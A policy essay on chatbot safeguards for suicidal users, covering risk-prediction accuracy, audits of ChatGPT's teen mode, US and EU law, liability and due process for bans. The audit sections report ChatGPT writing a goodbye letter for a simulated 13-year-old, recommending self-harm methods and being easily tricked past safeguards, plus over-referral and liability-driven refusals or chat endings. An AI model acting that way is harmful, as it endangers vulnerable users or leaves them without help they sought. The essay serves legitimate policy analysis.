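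No published study appears to have measured how many users have stopped confiding in chatbots since companies announced their reporting policies. Chatbot users may be more or less willing to confide than therapy clients, because typing to a machine feels private but the company can keep a record.

### How well anyone can predict suicide

A company choosing a heavier step needs to know which users are likely to act on suicidal thoughts. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) analysed 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. They hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many weak predictors.

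Bradley Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 computer models that predict suicide risk. Most classified at least 80% of people correctly. But suicide is so rare that, in most of the models, no more than 1% of the people labelled high risk went on to die by suicide.

Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a newer review of 53 machine learning studies, which covered more than 35 million health records. The programs correctly classified most people who would not harm themselves. But more than half of those who later died by suicide or came to hospital after self-harm had been rated low risk, and only about 6% of those rated high risk died by suicide. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* notes that clinical guidelines now advise against using risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people, and recommend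 a full assessment and a shared safety plan.

These programs mostly used medical records. A conversation may give current language models more information, especially when the user describes a plan, but suicide attempts would still be hard to predict because they are rare and often impulsive.

An inaccurate prediction can still be useful if the response to it is gentle. Veterans Affairs flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk and asks clinicians to review their care and contact them. John McCarthy and colleagues (2021) found that the programme was associated with more outpatient appointments and 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts, with no difference in deaths. Most of the patients it flagged would never have died by suicide, but an extra appointment did them little harm.

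### What a flag is worth

For a chatbot, the first task is easier than predicting a death. It is to detect users who show signs of risk now. Suppose that 0.15% of users do, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and that an automated detector catches 90% of them and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are assumptions. Among a million users, the share of flags that are right is

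**(0.90 × 1,500) ÷ (0.90 × 1,500 + 0.01 × 998,500) = 1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%**

Then suppose that human reviewers keep 90% of the true cases and mistakenly keep 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | At risk | Not at risk | Share of flags that are right | At-risk users missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | – | – |
| After the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| After human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |

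If the detector caught everyone at risk, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 12% to 13%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of people not at risk instead of 1%, the share would be 57%, though a stricter detector usually misses more real cases. The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If they kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, only 38% of the cases they passed on would be real.

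For every million users, reviewers would read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk. With a billion weekly users, the detector would produce about 11 million flags a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take roughly 24,000 full-time staff, so a real company has to use a stricter detector, review only some of the flags or let many cases wait.

The detector alone produces more than seven wrong flags for every right one. Acting on its flags is worthwhile only if the good a step does one person at risk outweighs the harm to seven others. A direct question or a dismissible banner easily meets this standard, but an account ban does not. After review, there are about two wrong flags for every five right ones. That may be accurate enough to justify messaging a friend the user chose in advance, since an unnecessary message usually leads only to an awkward phone call.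 It is much less clear that it justifies telling a relative the user has been avoiding.

Sending police on the same evidence would mean 499 visits per million users each week to people who were not at risk. Across a billion users, that is about half a million mistaken visits a week. Most of the people flagged correctly showed signs of risk but will not make an attempt. If 1% of the 1,500 made an attempt that week, and they were no easier to detect than the rest, about 12 of them would be among the 1,714 cases that remained after review. A police referral or an emergency call therefore needs more evidence than a flag and a reviewer's agreement, such as an overdose already taken, or a stated plan with a time and the means at hand.

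The estimate should also include deterrence. If fear of being reported led one in five of the 1,500 users at risk to say nothing, the detector could not flag those 300 users. That is more than the 285 whom the detector and the reviewers together miss, and the 300 would also not be asked the question or given the helpline.

### Tests of the safeguards in use

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, its safeguards appeared good but not reliable in October 2025. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines and similar resources 9% of the time. This figure apparently comes from a test on deliberately difficult conversations and so does not measure the failure rate in ordinary ones. The next month, Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of support for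 teenagers. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

The most detailed audit is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Testers posing as teenagers sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched in August and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows what share of the replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

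| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm alone, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. That is less worrying if a teenager is more likely to approach an aunt than to call a hotline, and the clinical reviewers often thought the content of the replies was sound. The loss of questions is harder to excuse, because asking one is among the best light responses. Before the launch, virtually all replies to these prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% did.

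The chatbot also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts judged that none of them called for one. Each referral is harmless, but a teenager who sees one every time may stop reading them.

Notices to parents failed in the opposite way, by arriving late or not at all. On more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, testers described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour without setting off an alert. Accounts they had used for such conversations for weeks produced four alerts. Two arrived within an hour, one took three hours and one took three days. None included the time of the conversation.

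OpenAI objected that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and told reporters that much of the testing might have ended too soon. Some accounts had been linked for less time than that, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that others linked for longer also produced no alerts. The institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious one conversation is. If so, OpenAI may have chosen a strict trigger to avoid false alarms, which is defensible for such an intrusive step. But the alert would then not protect a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, however clearly they say it. The institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within fifteen minutes.

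OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the audit's two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the differences. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not calculate how well its raters agreed, and it gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. The testers were adults following scripts, so the results cover replies and alerts but not effects on actual teenagers.

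A second audit, *Safety Not Found*, appeared in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. The chatbot wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old, and alerts to parents failed in almost all cases. Newsroom America names the publisher as the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", almost certainly a mistake for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The publisher describes the earlier *Fake Friend* study as its own, and the campaign group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* lists that study among its work.

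The two audits agree about the alerts but not about the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT did not generally provide methods of self-harm, while *Safety Not Found* reports that it recommended some. Different prompts could explain this, especially if one group pressed ChatGPT harder. The campaign group is helping Oregon with a lawsuit against OpenAI, which gives it a stake in the result, though that doesn't make the transcripts false. Its 41% figure is how often the safeguards failed on prompts chosen to test them, so it doesn't show how often they fail in children's ordinary conversations.

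## Laws that require safeguards and who must justify a restriction

American states have begun to require crisis safeguards in chatbots before there is good evidence about which ones work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (Hanson) reports that nearly a dozen states have passed laws requiring operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. These laws set a minimum response but give very little guidance on when a response restricts the user too much.

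### What the statutes and bills require

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, so it probably covers general chatbots like ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish its details. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

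New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to DeFiore, a lawyer at Manatt. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to a service such as 988, the national crisis line.

The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), became law in May 2026, according to the law firm Hunton, and its chatbot rules start in January 2027. It also covers imminent physical violence. A user who clearly expresses a risk must get a referral to resources that include 988. If the user does so again, the next referral must follow "clinical best practices and expertise". This is a small graduated response that at least allows for the possibility that a first referral may fail. For users under 18, operators must take measures to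 stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging them from seeking an adult's help, or acting lonely when they want to leave.

None of these three laws requires an operator to contact a relative or the police, and none forbids it.

Other measures would exclude a whole group of users. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature gave final approval in June to S 9051, which bars companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s and allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* targets unsafe features, and a company could keep its teenage users under such a rule by removing those features. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) recounts that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because its prohibitions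 were so broad that they might have kept children from using chatbots at all.

In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports a unanimous committee vote on 30 April. The bill then awaited action by the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington. Civil liberties groups told The Record that the bill's language is too broad (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

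The House passed a milder package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and let states adopt stronger rules, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced rival bills, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The state laws may not last either, because a Senate draft would override state AI laws and give AI firms a duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

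| Law or bill | Step it fixes | Group it bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referral, break reminders for minors | None | How to detect risk, and any step beyond a referral |
| New York companion law | Crisis referral | None | What counts as reasonable effort |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Two stages of referral | None | The detection method and the form of the second referral |
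| New York S 9051 | – | Under-18s, from companion chatbots | How companies respond to adults |
| GUARD Act | Notice that the chatbot is neither human nor a professional | Under-18s, from companion chatbots | How companies respond to adults in crisis |
| KIDS Act | Notice that the chatbot is AI | None | Whether states go further |

### "Evidence-based" detection

California requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", and Connecticut requires such methods for detecting risk. *SB 5 in Five*, from the privacy law think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Connecticut does not define the term. Systems would differ greatly depending on whether it means that researchers have validated the detector on chatbot users, that the detector draws on published warning signs, or just that a clinician advised the company.

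No method predicts suicide well. Hanson, writing for the same think tank, adds that chatbots respond fairly well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to vague ones. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Connecticut avoids part of the problem by covering only expressions that *clearly* indicate a risk. That wording reduces false alarms but lets companies ignore users who only hint at a risk.

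The requirement also reduces users' privacy. A company must examine what users write to identify which of them to refer, so even a law that requires only a banner in effect requires monitoring. Hanson warns that an inference about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut. One law could therefore require an operator to make an inference whose use another law strictly limits. Deleting the inference as soon as the banner appears would ease the conflict but make errors harder to investigate.

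From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This number is nearly useless alone, because false detections and a large number of users in distress both raise it. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits. According to a later California Legislature analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes.

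### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Most of these laws also require notices telling users that they are talking to a machine. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, doubts that the notices do much. Oduro works at Data & Society, a research institute that has spent more than a year interviewing chatbot users, clinicians and developers. The participants generally knew they were talking to a machine and found comfort in it anyway, often when they were alone and upset. A notice that tells people what they already know will not protect them from becoming dependent.

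Interviews cannot show how rare confusion is. Someone in a psychotic episode might be confused, but may not believe the notice. The notice is also poorly timed. Connecticut lets operators show it to adults at the start and then once every three hours, so a man who opens the app at midnight and is in danger by 12:30 would see it only once, before he had said anything.

Oduro would keep notices but have them describe the system's limits and the signs of dependence, and show them during emotionally heavy exchanges. Oduro also wants laws to restrict designs that discourage users from leaving. Connecticut's rules for minors do some of this. Because they restrict the chatbot rather than the user, they are less restrictive than banning teenagers from using chatbots.

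### Fixed rules or discretion

Supporters of fixed rules distrust the companies' motives. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in a letter printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, calls for "red lines" in place of best practices. The founder argues that a company that profits from keeping users engaged will not reliably fix a product that makes them dependent, and that correction becomes harder once the product is in use. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms have pressed for wording in safety laws that would exempt some of their key products.

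A fixed rule is also fast, because nobody has to deliberate before a helpline number appears. It treats people equally, since two users who write the same sentence get the same response, regardless of which reviewer is on duty or how sympathetic each user sounds.

The case for discretion is that the same sentence can mean different things. A rule triggered by certain words will treat a grieving widow, a crime novelist and a man with pills in his hand the same way. Rules can also become outdated. If a trial showed next year that asking a direct question works better than showing a crisis line number, a company would still have to show the number. Mullin (2026) makes a related objection to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mullin thinks families should decide for themselves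 how closely to supervise a teenager. Ambrose, too, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age checks and bans.

A proposal in the same set of letters, from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues at Harvard, falls between the two positions. It would make a minor choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation. The role would then be locked, with duties attached, and companies could disable some roles for younger users. The proposal sets a procedure but leaves families some choice. It would need an exception for emergencies, because a fifteen-year-old may well tell a chatbot in the tutor role about wanting to die.

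Fixed rules work best for the least restrictive steps. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does so little harm that the law can require it without a review of each case. For bans and messages to parents, it makes more sense for the law to set the procedure, such as who must read the conversation first, than the outcome.

### Whether liability makes companies too cautious

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the threat of lawsuits leads companies to protect themselves in ways that may harm users. No company can prevent every suicide, so one that may have to pay whenever someone dies after a conversation will give out the 988 hotline number at any sign of distress or end the chat. Those responses may shame people, or silence those who came to a chatbot because they did not want a hotline. Miers and Yeh cite a survey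 of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. They suggest shielding developers from liability, much as the law shields websites from liability for what their users post.

The survey shows that some users value these conversations, but it can't show how many others a chatbot harmed. The argument also fits some laws better than others. SB 243 allows claims only for injuries that result from breaking the statute, so an operator that follows its protocol has some protection. Operators face a larger legal risk from ordinary lawsuits over negligence and defective products, which SB 243 still allows. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers.

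Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide, because they think the company was too permissive. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no intervention followed. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of a good safeguard, because a step that has failed a hundred times is no longer an adequate alternative to a stronger one.

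The lawsuits that states brought against OpenAI in 2026 make broader claims. Florida sued in June and eight other states followed in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. On this view, liability corrects a company's incentive to prolong conversations, because without it the company gains from every extra hour and pays nothing when a conversation leads to harm.

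Both sides have identified a real incentive. The Raines asked the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm methods and alert parents, so their suit does push towards heavier steps, as Miers and Yeh would predict. Whether those steps go further than necessary depends on the user, and alerting the parents of a boy whom the system had flagged hundreds of times is not obviously excessive.

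A family can sue for large damages after a death. A woman whose brother got a needless message about her state of mind has a smaller loss, which may be hard to prove, and she may have agreed to the message in the terms of service. A company that compares these legal risks will therefore lean towards telling the brother. General immunity from these lawsuits would remove this pressure, but also the reason to fix a dangerous product. A narrower defence, for companies that can show they chose a tested step and recorded why, would reward them for making the comparison that the least restrictive alternative principle requires.

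### How American courts test such laws

The First Amendment limits governments, so it applies to these statutes but not to a company's own rules. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they checked visitors' ages. Five justices upheld an order blocking the law because the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well. Parents could install filters that restricted their children without restricting other adults, and filters could also block foreign sites that American prosecutors could not reach. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that filters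 already existed and children were still seeing the material, so relying on them meant doing nothing new. His objection applies to any claim that parental controls make a chatbot law unnecessary, since parents already have them and many do not use them.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but they showed only correlation and small effects. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The industry's own age ratings were also already keeping most such games from children. A state defending a chatbot ban would have to meet that standard with evidence that is largely lawsuits, audits of scripted conversations and a few small studies.

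The Court used a weaker test in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required age checks on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. The justices voted six to three to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Texas should have had to show this, and that the law might have passed the stricter test anyway.

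Much therefore depends on which test applies to chatbots. *Paxton* concerned material that minors had no right to see. Minors have a right to receive most of what they discuss with chatbots, such as algebra or a grandmother's death, so a ban on teenagers using chatbots looks closer to the law in *Brown*. If strict scrutiny applied, the government would have to defend the GUARD Act by explaining why Connecticut's less restrictive approach would not work.

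All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which remains unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old.

No court appears to have decided whether a companion chatbot law is constitutional. The nearest rulings concern social media, and they conflict:

- A judge blocked Colorado's required notices to minors about the health effects of social media in November 2025, finding that they probably failed strict scrutiny (Mealey's' *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025)).
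- In Arkansas, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction (2025)* stopped a law that made platforms liable for certain harmful effects on users.
- Virginia could not enforce daily time limits for minors after a ruling in February 2026, which Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, describes.
- Ohio won in a federal appeals court in June 2026 over its own restrictions on minors. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the site Techdirt, had warned that *Paxton* would spread beyond pornography.
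- A Californian judge refused in August 2026 to block limits on personalised feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports the reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech.

The Colorado ruling suggests that mandatory chatbot notices may be open to legal challenge, although "this is an AI" is a plain fact and easier to defend than a disputed claim about health. The Arkansas order matters more for liability, because it shows that states may have trouble penalising a company for a product's effects on its users. The "mirror" argument applies poorly to chatbots, because a feed selects what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes new sentences even when it agrees with everything the user says.

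In one ruling that does concern an AI tool, Elon Musk's company xAI failed to stop Minnesota from banning software that makes fake nude images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. The decision was based partly on xAI's almost three-month delay in suing, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a law on conversations with people in distress.

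### The European test

Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on any Charter right, including privacy, only if the limit is provided for by law, respects the "essence" of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to protecting other people's rights. American strict scrutiny, unlike this proportionality test, covers only some rights and some laws.

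The difference matters most for monitoring. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records could help. But the directive covered people with no connection to any crime and set no adequate limits on who could see the data. A European law that made chatbot companies scan every conversation for signs of suicide would face the same objection. Such a law would be more likely to survive if the scan only triggered a message to the user and the company kept no record and showed nobody the text.

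Like the First Amendment, the Charter applies mainly to public authorities, but European legislators have turned parts of it into duties for companies. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users specific reasons when they suspend an account, online platforms to handle complaints, and the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits. It is less clear how far these duties cover a private chat with a model.

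### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Governments can also restrict a model itself, which affects every user at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

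Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy. That aim is legitimate but too general to settle whether withdrawal was necessary. "National security" could cover a model that helps someone break into a power grid, one that a rival state could copy, or one that officials had not finished testing. Each danger has different remedies that are milder than withdrawal.

| Lighter option | When it might have been enough | Why it might have failed |
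|---|---|---|
| Block foreign users only | The danger came from access abroad | Users can disguise where they are |
| Refuse one class of requests | The danger came from a single capability | Users may find ways round the refusal |
| Limit access to vetted customers | The danger came from open access | A vetted account can be stolen |
| Set a deadline for more tests | Officials were unsure how serious the danger was | Harm could occur before the deadline |

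OpenAI initially restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which shows that limited access was a practical option. If the withdrawn models could safely return on 1 July, after nineteen days, either the danger had proved smaller than officials feared or a measure short of withdrawal had become adequate. A short withdrawal while engineers build a safeguard can be the least restrictive step that works, but the government would need to show that no milder measure would have been enough during those weeks.

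Outsiders cannot check whether it could. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy may be necessary, since a full explanation could reveal to attackers what the model can do. A judge or an inspector could still examine the evidence in private, but this is harder to arrange here because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies. In *Ashcroft* the government had to prove that filters would not work, whereas under export controls the company and its customers have little chance to make it explain why it did not choose a milder restriction.

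### When a company acts alone

A user whom a company bans or reports is in an even weaker position. The company decides what the danger is, which steps to consider and what to tell the user, and no constitutional test applies. In practice the burden falls on the user, who has to object without knowing how the company made its decision. The chatbot laws do little to change this. California will count helpline notices, but not bans, messages to relatives or police referrals.

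Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies selling AI subscriptions in the state to tell customers in writing what limits they may impose in response to a customer's conduct, and whether they have discretion to cut off access. The duty covers only paying customers and applies when they subscribe or renew. It does not require notice when a company restricts or closes an account, though a useful notice would normally come at that point.

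Notice is of limited use without reasons. A user who is told only "You violated our policies" has nothing specific to answer. If the notice says "a reviewer read your message of 3 May as a threat against your manager", the user can explain that it was a line from a play. Companies object that detailed reasons teach dangerous people how to avoid detection. This is a reasonable concern about disclosing the phrases that trigger a flag, but a weak reason for not telling someone which message caused the ban.

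An appeal needs a new decision-maker, because a team that rereads the same text will usually reach the same decision. An appeal comes too late for a police referral, so a second person should approve the referral first. Someone outside the company could later examine the reviewers' record of the milder steps they rejected. In an emergency, the reviewers could write that record an hour after calling the police, and it would still serve its purpose.

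It takes an outside audit to find a detector that is wrong about a whole group of users, such as people who write in dialect, because individual appeals will not reveal the problem. The auditor needs access to cases the company dismissed as well as those it acted on. Oduro proposes independent audits and reports of false positives, false negatives and the time taken to hand a user to a human. Those figures would be much more useful than California's count of referrals. Two companies could each report 100,000 referrals when one had missed 5,000 users at risk and the other 50,000, and only the audit would show the difference. False negatives are the hardest figure to obtain, because the company has to sample conversations that nothing flagged, which reduces privacy for more users.

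Chatbot companies do not meet the conditions on which *Youngberg*'s deference to hospital staff depends, though they could argue that their trained reviewers deserve the same deference. Hospital professionals can examine the patient and return the next day, and a licensing board can discipline many of them. Their professions also have accepted standards that a court can use to judge a decision. No comparable standards exist for deciding from a chat log whether to call someone's mother, so courts that deferred to reviewers now would be accepting whatever each company happened to do.

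Deferring to companies could become more reasonable if clinicians and companies agreed on standards and outsiders tested them. Until then, the more restrictive a measure is, the more a company should have to justify it. A company need not justify each helpline banner if it has evidence that its policy works. If it bans a user, it should be able to give them a reason and a real appeal. If it tells a relative or the police about a user, it should be able to defend that decision to an independent reviewer.
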